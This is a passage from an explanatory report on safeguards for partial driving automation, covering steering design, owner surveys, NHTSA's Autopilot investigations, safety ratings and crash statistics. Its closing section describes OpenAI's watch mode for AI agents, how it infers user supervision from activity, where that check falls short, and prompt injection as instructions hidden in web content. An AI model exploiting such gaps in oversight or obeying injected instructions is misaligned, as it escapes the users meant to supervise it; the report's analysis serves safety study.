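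Carmakers can reduce both problems by having the system switch to a more limited mode, as BlueCruise does, but this increases the risk of mode confusion. Switching the system off completely is easier for drivers to understand but more abrupt.

These objections are stronger for some conditions than for others. The type of road and the maximum speed are known in advance and rarely change without notice, so firm limits on them do little harm beyond inconveniencing the driver. The response to poor visibility and work zones should be more gradual, such as a lower speed and earlier warnings. The automation should end only if the driver does not respond or conditions get worse.

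### The Stay in Your Lane Act

The U.S. Senate's *Stay in Your Lane Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 17 December 2025, would require each manufacturer to define the conditions in which its system is designed to function safely and to ensure that the system does not operate outside them. The manufacturer would also have to send that definition to NHTSA and publish the same text on its website. A manufacturer whose system operated outside the defined conditions could face civil penalties. The requirements would take effect 180 days after the bill became law.

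The bill covers any system that steers and controls speed together on a sustained basis, which includes Level 2. It would therefore rule out Tesla's argument that design-domain limits do not apply to Autopilot. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told a House subcommittee in January that Congress should bring Level 2 into federal safety programmes for automated vehicles. It pointed out that Level 2 cars have been implicated in far more deaths and injuries than cars at Levels 3 to 5 combined. This shows the size of the problem but not the relative risk per mile, because Level 2 cars are also far more common.

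The bill's main weakness is that manufacturers would define their own limits. A company could declare a very broad domain and comply by doing little. Tesla has already advertised, in a post that NHTSA quotes, that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". The bill restrains such claims by defining "safely" as presenting no more than an inconsequential risk, so a broad declaration would be a written commitment that regulators could test against crash data. But the bill does not set out how NHTSA should verify that the software keeps to the declared limits, which is what the NTSB asked for in H-17-38. The software would also need to recognise any conditions the declaration excluded, such as dense fog.

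The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *Stay in Your Lane Act* page, a legislative tracker, still listed it at the committee stage in June 2026. A press release that month from Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) mentioned the bill's introduction but no later progress. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee has passed a broader vehicle-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026, which addresses misleading claims about automation, according to Consumer Reports (2026). The Stay in Your Lane Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

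## Shared steering and what drivers are led to expect

Monitoring, warnings and lockouts are meant to keep drivers attentive while the car does most of the driving. Carmakers can instead leave the driver some of the steering. The NTSB considers designs that "promote driver engagement" a stronger approach than telling drivers to pay attention or warning them when they don't.

### When the driver nudges the wheel

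A driver passing a wide truck may want to move to the far side of the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how four systems responded when a driver did this. Tesla's Autopilot stopped centering the car, and the driver had to switch it back on. General Motors' Super Cruise also stopped, but could restart by itself once the driver had returned to the center of the lane and stopped steering. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept lane centering on while the driver steered within the lane, which is called cooperative steering.

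A designer of shared steering has to decide how firmly the automation holds the wheel against the driver, which is part of its control authority. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura explain in *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS* that power steering normally adds the driver's force to a weighted correction from the automation. Reducing the weight makes it easier for the driver to steer against the automation, but the car then follows the centre of the lane less precisely. Lowering the override threshold, the force at which the automation yields, involves the same trade-off.

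A simple model treats lane centering as a spring that pulls the car back to the middle:

force the driver needs = stiffness × distance from the centre

drift from an outside push = push ÷ stiffness

Suppose the stiffness is 10 newton-metres of steering torque per metre. The driver then needs 3 newton-metres to hold the car 30 cm to one side, and a sloping road that pulls with 0.5 newton-metres moves the car 5 cm. At a quarter of the stiffness, the driver needs only 0.75 newton-metres to hold the car 30 cm to one side, but the same slope moves it 20 cm.

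The NTSB and Fuchs and colleagues both see a benefit in this wandering, because a driver who notices that the car does not hold its line may be slower to believe that it can drive itself. The idea fits the complacency experiment in which variable reliability kept people alert, but Fuchs and colleagues do not test it. There is also a case for precise steering. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) cites Consumer Reports and Euro NCAP for the view that a competent system is more predictable for its driver.

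In *The Rules of Engagement* (2024), the chapter that the NTSB cites on this point, Fuchs and colleagues propose a control method that avoids the trade-off without settling for a loose hold on the lane. The driver's force shifts the car's target position, which the automation then holds tightly. In their earlier paper, they warn that such precise centering could make drivers trust a Level 2 car too much, so they add a rule that the car helps only while the driver is applying force. When the car is well centered and the driver applies none, the centering switches off. If the driver lets go for long, only the separate lane-departure feature keeps the car in its lane.

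They tried this with six experienced drivers on one kilometre of straight road at 50 km/h. Each drove three times by hand, three times with conventional lane centering and three times with the new version. The researchers measured the power each driver put into the wheel:

driver power = torque × speed at which the wheel turns

Drivers put in almost no power with conventional centering, more with the new version and most when steering by hand, which confirms that the new version leaves them some work. It doesn't show that they watched the road, because the researchers measured neither gaze nor responses to hazards, and had told everyone to keep their hands on the wheel. Fuchs and colleagues nevertheless suggest that such designs could make driver monitoring unnecessary and so save money. They work for JTEKT, a steering supplier with a commercial interest in that conclusion.

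### What owners say they would do

The IIHS steering survey is much larger but relies entirely on self-report. Between August 2023 and March 2024, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed online 1,260 regular users of the four systems, about 315 for each make. Participants watched videos of the automation driving on a clear highway, then passing a pickup and trailer that sat on the lane line, then approaching the same trailer as it weaved in and out of its lane. After each video, they said how they would steer and how many hands they would keep on the wheel.

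| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering stays on while the driver steers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would steer to one side, clear road | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Would steer to one side, weaving trailer | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Would have no hands on the wheel, clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Would have no hands on the wheel, weaving trailer | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

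After adjusting for how often people normally drove hands-free, the researchers found that owners of cooperative systems were 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel near the weaving trailer. The absolute gap is small, roughly 5% against 10%, because few owners of any make said they would do this. The gap in the share who said they would steer is larger, at about 43% against 33%.

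Mueller's plausible explanation is that drivers may put off steering if it switches the automation off, because it is a nuisance to keep switching it back on. Tesla users interviewed in earlier research described a similar reluctance. But the owners chose their own cars, and people who like to steer may prefer certain makes. Most owners in each of the four groups also believed that their system stayed on when they steered, which was wrong for the Tesla and GM systems. Any effect of the design must therefore work mainly through habit.

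A bigger obstacle is that most owners do not want to steer, and cooperative steering lets them take part without requiring it. Between 66% and 76% of each group preferred to let the system handle things on its own, and only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved.

### A Volvo that steered for longer

The NTSB also cites *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer stretches of uninterrupted steering lead to much more distraction. The paper reports the four-week Volvo S90 trial described earlier. Its evidence is stronger than a survey's in one respect, because analysts used video to code what drivers did.

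Their preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), gives enough detail to check the NTSB's reading. After a software update in June 2017, the Volvo kept steering in places where its steering had previously switched off, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. The July 2018 update made the reminders to steer more urgent. The table combines both halves of the month, weighted by hours driven. "Distracted" means using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects.

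| Drivers | Hours with automation steering | Distracted, automation steering | Distracted, driving by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10) | 2.6 | 11% | 14% |
| After the steering update (10) | 3.0 | 11% | 12% |
| After both updates (9) | 25.9 | 32% | 17% |

Over the whole month, distraction did not rise after the first update, which is evidence against longer steering as the cause. However, three hours or less of driving per group is too little to rule out an effect. Distraction jumped in the final group, the frequent highway drivers, whose training had also emphasised the benefits of the automation. Reagan and colleagues suggest that long exposure to roads where the system works well may explain why these drivers became distracted so early.

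The trial also complicates the case for shared steering. Volvo told the researchers that its updates let drivers steer more before lane centering dropped out, so the later software was more cooperative as well as more persistent. While the automation was steering, drivers in the final group had both hands off the wheel less than 2% of the time, but they were distracted nearly a third of the time.

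### What owners think the car can do

A driver who believes the car can drive unsupervised has little reason to share the steering. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 owners by phone and online in 2021. They asked whether owners were comfortable letting the car drive while they looked away from the road, which no Level 2 system allows.

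| | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable not watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Think texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Think texting is safe with the system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Had a hand on the wheel at their last sudden intervention | 53% | 76% | 77% |

The last row covers only the quarter to half of each group who had needed to intervene suddenly because the car did something unexpected.

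ProPILOT Assist required hands on the wheel and stayed on when the driver steered, so its low figure fits the case for engagement by design. Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving and had the highest figure, even though it tracked drivers' eyes with a camera. But the survey doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the systems and how much from the kinds of people who buy them. About 60% of the Super Cruise owners were 55 or older, compared with about 30% of the Autopilot owners. Also, 90% of the Super Cruise owners answered by phone, compared with only a third of the Autopilot owners, and people may admit to different things on the phone and online.

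The headline figures also combine different risks, because owners had different roads in mind. Among owners comfortable not watching, 95% of Super Cruise users were thinking of free-flowing, limited-access highways. Half of the Autopilot users included major roads with traffic lights, and 43% included low-speed local roads, where a missed hazard is more likely to be a pedestrian or crossing traffic.

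The IIHS thought that marketing as well as design probably contributed to these differences, according to ETSC's *US drivers admit to using semi-automated systems*. Super Cruise owners were more willing to look away than Autopilot owners, even though the name "Super Cruise" implies less automation, so the product name cannot be the whole explanation. Drivers also do not reliably learn what a system does from its advertising. In the later steering survey, 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners did not think their heavily advertised hands-free systems were meant for extended hands-free driving. Meanwhile, 45% of Tesla owners thought that Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel, let them drive hands-free for 30 seconds or more.

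Misunderstanding the system is dangerous mainly when drivers overestimate it. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems* links overestimation to reduced attention, slower responses and phone use. Carmakers may not be eager to correct this mistake. Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that they can have a strong incentive to blur the line between a supervised system and a driverless one.

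### California and the name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla over the names it used to advertise its driving automation. The department said that Tesla's cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements ran or at any time since, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*.

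On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted an administrative law judge's decision against Tesla. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) states that Tesla broke the law by using "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly in its marketing. The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to make changes. Fox Business reports that Tesla was given 60 days, while Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports 90.

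Tesla complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already changed the name of Full Self-Driving to make clear that a driver must supervise it. On 17 February 2026 the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend the licences.

Tesla changed its wording under the threat of losing sales, but the case did not measure how much the old names had contributed to misuse. A clearer name is most likely to help people who have not yet used the system, such as buyers and renters. Experienced drivers also learn from using the car, and each uneventful trip gives them more reason to think it needs less supervision than the manual requires. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in any of the Level 2 crashes it investigated.

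### How far engagement by design can go

The best-supported benefit of shared steering is physical. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers who already had their hands on the wheel responded sooner and made smaller corrections. This matters most when the automation steers wrongly, as it did in the Mountain View crash.

Shared steering matters less when the driver has not recognised the hazard. In the test-track experiment described earlier, 28% of drivers crashed into an obstacle they were looking at, although reminders had kept their hands on the wheel. Regular steering might have weakened their belief that the car would cope, but the experiment did not test that. Drivers also have very little steering to do on a straight highway, and Mueller and colleagues consider keeping them involved there an unsolved problem.

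Hands-free driving limits shared steering more severely, because a driver with both hands in his lap does none of the steering and cannot feel the automation's corrections through the wheel. The NTSB accepts that looser lane centering helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel. In the two Ford crashes it investigated, BlueCruise allowed cooperative steering, but neither driver was using it.

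Hands-free systems therefore still depend on monitoring the driver, and some evidence suggests that this can work. *FAT Schriftenreihe 369*, a report in a German car-industry research series, found that drivers using hands-free Level 2 systems watched the road at least as much as those using hands-on systems. They also took no longer to intervene when the automation reached its limits, provided that a glance-tracking system kept them sufficiently involved. If that holds outside the industry's own research, the NTSB's ranking is too simple. Shared steering may be the better safeguard in hands-on systems, but it cannot replace a camera in hands-free ones.

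## Whether the safeguards have reduced misuse and crashes

Investigators have good evidence that weak safeguards contributed to crashes. It is harder to show that stronger ones have prevented any, because crash reports are incomplete and carmakers do not have to supply the mileage needed to calculate crash rates.

### 956 Autopilot crashes

In June 2022, NHTSA expanded its study of Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes into a much larger investigation. By the time it closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at the time or shortly before. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency set aside 489 of them because there was too little information, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The breakdown below comes from NHTSA's *Additional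 Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently overrode the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 195 | 294 | 489 | 16 |

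NHTSA studied in-car video, event recorders and data logs for the earlier crashes, but relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts for the later ones. Frontal collisions fell from 57% of the retained crashes in the first period to 31% in the second, while the share of crashes on slippery roads doubled. Because the sources also changed, the shift may reflect which crashes reached NHTSA rather than a change in how people drove.

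The frontal collisions are the clearest evidence of inattention. NHTSA could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 143 earlier ones. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 with ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight. Logs from 135 crashes showed how the driver reacted. Drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

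One of the fatal crashes happened in July 2023 in Warrenton, Virginia, where a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway. The fatal crashes in Williston and Delray Beach had happened in much the same way years earlier. In March 2023, another Model Y hit and seriously injured a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the Virginia crash, and could have avoided the North Carolina one or made it less severe.

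NHTSA's figures include no comparison with people driving by hand, who also hit stopped vehicles, so they can't show how many of the 211 crashes would have happened without Autopilot. But the drivers in those crashes had met Tesla's requirements for engagement and still did not react in time, which shows that the requirements did not ensure attention.

The accidental overrides involved mode confusion. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which steers, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls speed. If the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed with nobody steering and drifted out of the lane. In 43 of the 55 earlier cases, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override.

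Driver monitoring could have done less to prevent the 145 crashes on slippery roads. Once the tyres lost their grip, the car generally left its lane almost immediately, so even a watchful driver had little time to recover. Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in such conditions, but the software allowed it. These crashes are therefore better evidence for limiting where and when the system runs than for checking drivers' attention more closely.

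### Weak controls on a capable system

NHTSA attributed the pattern to a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority". Usage controls, such as attention checks and geofences, limit who can use the automation, where and how. Control authority includes how much of the driving the system does and how firmly it holds the wheel.

Capable steering and a lax attention check are more dangerous together than either is alone. When a system steers weakly or drops out, the driver often has to keep working, so a lax check matters less. A system that steers well for long stretches removes that work, so the check has to do more to keep the driver involved. Autopilot was easy to switch on, gave drivers confidence and resisted their attempts to steer, but required little evidence that they were paying attention.

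The agency compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for this combination. It based the comparison on design features, such as how each system responded to manual steering, along with hands-on tests and information from the manufacturers. The comparison does not show that Tesla's cars crashed more often.

### The five changes in the 2023 recall

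Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. Tesla accepted in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. NHTSA lists five changes in it, each aimed at a different problem.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of whether the car is steering | Optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the lever instead of two; overriding the steering then switches off the cruise control as well |
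| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | One-week suspension after repeated strikes |
| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the central screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

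The first change is potentially the most useful, because it does not rely on a driver noticing a message. If the cruise control switches off together with the steering, the car slows and the driver can feel the change. But Tesla left the setting off by default in cars that received the update. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving.

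NHTSA had identified the problem as Autopilot use off the highway. With the second change, Tesla asked drivers for more attention there but still let them use Autopilot. That is consistent with Tesla's earlier position that the driver decides where a Level 2 system is suitable. The five changes did not include a software limit by type of road, which the NTSB had requested since 2017.

None of the five dealt directly with slippery roads, which accounted for almost a third of the crashes NHTSA retained. Tesla released separate updates to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when a film of water lifts the tyres off the road, and high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall, and later asked why it had left the updates out of the recall.

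Most of the package therefore depended on making drivers pay more attention. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automation, doubted how much that could help. She told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face forward with both eyes on the road and still be mentally "a million miles away". Her objection applies less to phone use, which a camera can sometimes detect.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 90% of the cars had received the software by the first quarterly report in 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. These figures include cars whose owners never turned on the optional setting, so unlike in most recalls, a high completion rate doesn't mean that nearly every owner had the repair.

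### Twenty crashes after the update

NHTSA opened a follow-up investigation on the day it closed the first one. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives three main reasons: updated cars were still crashing, early tests had raised concerns, and owners could decline or reverse part of the remedy.

NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software in about four and a half months, or between four and five a month. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override, so all three kinds of crash had continued. None of the 20 had a recorded injury. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had retained 216 crashes of the same three kinds, or about 18 a month.

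The two figures are not comparable, so the large improvement they suggest may not be real. The 20 came from a preliminary review, and many cars did not have the update for the whole period. Reports may also have arrived late. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025) after finding numerous reports of crashes from several months or more earlier. The rules required most of these crashes to be reported within one or five days of Tesla learning of them.

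A fair comparison needs the distance driven on Autopilot before and after the update:

crash rate = crashes with Autopilot on ÷ miles driven with Autopilot on

In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for this mileage, monthly from January 2021 until the recall and weekly afterwards. For the weeks after the recall, Tesla had to give separate figures for cars with and without the update. The agency also requested weekly counts of warnings and of cars with the one-pull setting on, and asked whether Tesla had ever predicted how many crashes that setting would prevent. With complete answers, NHTSA could estimate whether crash rates had fallen and check whether drivers were receiving more warnings.

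In the test mentioned earlier, the update made no detectable difference to when warnings began, but the test covered only cars with an obscured cabin camera. The update may still have helped when the camera had a clear view.

RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, which compiles the agency's records, still listed the follow-up as open in April 2026, two years after it began. NHTSA excluded FSD from the follow-up, so even a favourable result would not cover it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD, covering 2.9 million vehicles, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

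CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* reported that in at least six of those cases, cars using FSD ran red lights and hit other vehicles. Several had happened at one intersection in Maryland, where Tesla had since taken corrective action. The report linked no deaths to the problem. A driver supervising FSD at a red light has to notice that the car is not going to stop, and gets less warning than when approaching a stationary vehicle on a straight road.

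### How the IIHS rates safeguards

The IIHS tests safeguards directly, so it can rate them without waiting for crash data. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reported that one of 14 systems was rated acceptable, two marginal, and 11 poor.

In each test, the driver does something that a good system should detect, such as looking down at the steering wheel or holding a foam block the size of a phone. Testers also check whether the car detects a blocked camera and some attempts to trick the wheel sensor. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) specifies three runs of nearly every test and counts only the worst, so a system that works in only two of the three runs fails that test.

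For a top score on attention reminders, a car has to give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a message, within 10 seconds, and add a third kind or start slowing within 20 seconds. For a top score on emergency procedures, it has to begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. Lexus Teammate, the highest-rated system, began its warnings after four seconds and started to slow after 16. Seven systems failed to give two kinds of warning even within 15 seconds.

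The IIHS then adds up penalty points across seven categories. A poor score adds 30 points each for driver monitoring, attention reminders and emergency procedures, and 50 for safety features. The other three categories add at most 10 points each. A total of 10 to 29 is acceptable, 30 to 49 is marginal and anything higher is poor. The totals below are calculated from these weights and the category scores the IIHS publishes.

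| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Safety features | Penalty points | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Good | 21 | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | Acceptable | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Acceptable | Good | 50 | Poor |
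| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Poor | 73 | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | 110 | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | 130 | Poor |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | 143 | Poor |

BlueCruise monitors drivers better than its poor overall rating suggests. It tied with Ford's other system for the highest driver-monitoring score and was one of only four systems to meet every requirement for attention reminders. The poor rating comes from the safety-features category, which checks whether the automation will run with the seat belt unfastened or with emergency braking or lane-departure protection switched off. Without the 50 penalty points from that category, BlueCruise would have had 23 and an acceptable rating.

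A poor score for safety features is enough to make a system's overall rating poor, and eight of the 11 systems rated poor had such a score. The IIHS wants to stop drivers from using the automation without features proven to prevent crashes or injuries. That is sensible, but the overall rating is therefore not a good guide to how well a car detects inattention. For example, Super Cruise has a better overall rating than BlueCruise but a worse score for driver monitoring.

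The IIHS published these results nine days after the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia. Its tests had already found a related weakness, since BlueCruise did not detect when the driver's hands were holding the foam block. The tests were less suited to finding the weakness in the San Antonio crash, because the test driver looks down continuously, which triggers a timer that short glances at the road would have reset. The IIHS also tests on straight roads with clear lane lines, in daylight and good weather, while both Ford crashes happened at night.

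The IIHS expected rapid improvement because in each category at least one system did well, so carmakers could copy existing solutions. In January 2026 its list still had the same 14 systems, all from the 2021 to 2024 model years. The two Tesla entries used software from before the recall. The ratings therefore can't show whether the recall improved Autopilot, or whether carmakers have responded to the ratings.

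### Drivers' behaviour and insurance claims

The month-long Tesla and Volvo trials described earlier studied drivers rather than cars, and their results give little reason to think that reminders alone keep drivers attentive.

Experience may explain some of the differences between field studies. In 2019, Virginia Tech researchers working for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reported on two groups of drivers recorded on ordinary trips. People who owned cars with partial automation were almost twice as likely to be distracted when it was on as when it was off. People who had borrowed such cars for a few weeks were distracted more often when it was off. A short trial with new users can therefore make a system look safer than it will be once drivers are used to it.

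The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of the IIHS, looked for an effect on crashes by comparing insurance claims for BMW and Nissan models with and without partial automation. It did not find convincing evidence that the automation reduced claims beyond the reduction from crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking.

Claims data can easily miss a modest effect. Insurers generally know whether a car has partial automation, but not whether it was on during the crash. Suppose drivers use it for 20% of their mileage, crashes are equally likely on every mile, and the automation prevents a fifth of them while it is on. Total crashes then fall by only 4%:

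0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

A harmful effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect. People who pay for an expensive option may also drive differently from other buyers or live in different places. These studies make a large benefit unlikely, at least for the older systems they covered, but they do not show whether a car with good safeguards is safer than one with bad ones.

### Why crash counts cannot rank carmakers

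Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. Tesla has filed about 85% of the reports. Companies can report only the crashes they know about, so this share doesn't prove that Tesla's system is by far the most dangerous.

Tesla's cars generally send the company data after a crash that sets off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or another explosive safety device, if the antenna survives and there is a mobile signal. Most of the other companies that NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly from customers' claims. Ford also collects data from its cars, but the NTSB found that these data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive, because companies differ in how many crashes they report and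 where they get the information.

To see how large the distortion could be, suppose two carmakers each sell a system that has 1,000 crashes over the same mileage. The first company's cars alert it to every crash in which an airbag deploys. NHTSA says airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record, which would give 180 reports. The second company waits for customers to complain and hears of 30 crashes. The first company would then file 86% of the reports, although the two systems are equally safe.

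Tesla's system could still be less safe than the others, because the same data could hide a real difference. Tesla's own count may also be far too low, since the first company in the example never learns of 820 of its 1,000 crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla's data system had missed some crashes that happened with Autopilot on, including severe ones. The reports can therefore undercount Tesla's crashes even if they exaggerate its share of the total.

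NHTSA therefore examined how individual crashes happened, including how long the hazard was visible and what the driver did, rather than resting its case against Autopilot on a comparison of report counts. This was the right use of the data, because comparing counts would make a company with excellent crash reporting look worse than one that rarely learns of its crashes. Ranking companies by raw counts would also give them a reason to collect less data.

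### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla's finance chief reportedly claimed that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, showed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes". The two figures do not quite match, because 85% fewer crashes would make the car a little under seven times safer.

In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal called such claims misleading (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They made four criticisms of Tesla's method, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation.

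The most serious problem with Tesla's comparison is that it counted different kinds of crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed. For the national average, it used crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away, which include many milder ones. If Teslas and other cars each had ten tow-away crashes over the same distance, and airbags deployed in four of each ten, comparing Tesla's four with the other cars' ten would make Teslas look 60% safer even though there was no real difference. Federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, so Tesla could have made a direct comparison.

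Tesla also compared its cars with the average vehicle on American roads, which is much older. New cars from many companies have emergency braking and other features that reduce crashes whether or not the driver uses any automation. Comparing Teslas using FSD with recent cars from other makers, on similar roads, would come closer to isolating FSD's effect.

The third criticism concerns crashes that happen just after the automation switches off. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if it was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, compared with 30 seconds under NHTSA's order. A short window can leave out cases in which a driver took over from a dangerous manoeuvre and crashed anyway, while a long one can include crashes unrelated to the automation. Of the 55 accidental Autopilot overrides that NHTSA studied closely, 12 led to a crash five seconds or more later, so Tesla's rule would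 have missed about a fifth of them.

Tesla's crash count depends on its cars transmitting data. A crash that destroys the transmitting equipment may never be counted, and the senators say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor mobile coverage can affect its data.

All four problems make or could make FSD look better than it is, but they don't show that it is worse than an ordinary driver. Even a well-made statistic would measure FSD together with the person supervising it. A low crash rate could mean that the software drives well, that drivers often intervene to prevent crashes, or both, so it would be poor evidence that drivers can safely pay less attention.

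Outsiders cannot calculate a better figure, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Tesla also redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information. The senators asked NHTSA to collect mileage, road type and the methods behind any public safety claim, and to reply to their questions by 6 July 2026. NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. That purpose is reasonable, but the order does not give anyone the data to check what companies tell their customers.

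### A Florida jury divides the blame

Regulators can find a defect without deciding how much of a particular crash was the driver's fault, but a federal jury in Miami had to decide the driver's share in August 2025, for a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle while the driver was reaching for his dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

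The jury put compensation at $129 million. It held the driver, who had settled with the victims separately, two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish the company and discourage similar conduct, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla blamed the driver alone. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla said no car from 2019 or later would have prevented the crash. It asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and said it would appeal.

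The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Restricting Autopilot by road type would have kept it from steering there. But this might not have prevented the crash, because the driver might still have reached for his phone even if he had known he was steering the car himself.

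## How AI agents check for a user's attention and approval today

Carmakers try to measure whether a driver is paying attention, while developers of AI agents mostly check whether the user has approved a particular action. OpenAI built a control called watch mode that required the user to watch, but it has since withdrawn the agent most associated with that control. The replacement agent keeps working after the user has closed the computer.

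### Watch mode

OpenAI introduced watch mode in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that mistakes can do more harm on some websites than on others. On an email site, for example, Operator might accidentally share sensitive information. Watch mode paused Operator on these higher-risk sites whenever the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning.

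Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with other tools. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode turned on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI wanted watch mode to limit the agent's mistakes, harmful requests from users, and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other content the agent reads.

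Watch mode inferred supervision from whether the user was active and whether the conversation was still open. Neither signal shows where the user is looking. Someone who scrolls now and then during a phone call would pass, and the system might treat a user who reads every step without touching the mouse as inactive and pause needlessly.

Watch mode did not hold each action for review, so even a user who was watching closely had to spot a mistake before the agent completed it. It also applied only in contexts that OpenAI judged sensitive, so an agent could edit an important document on any other site without supervision.

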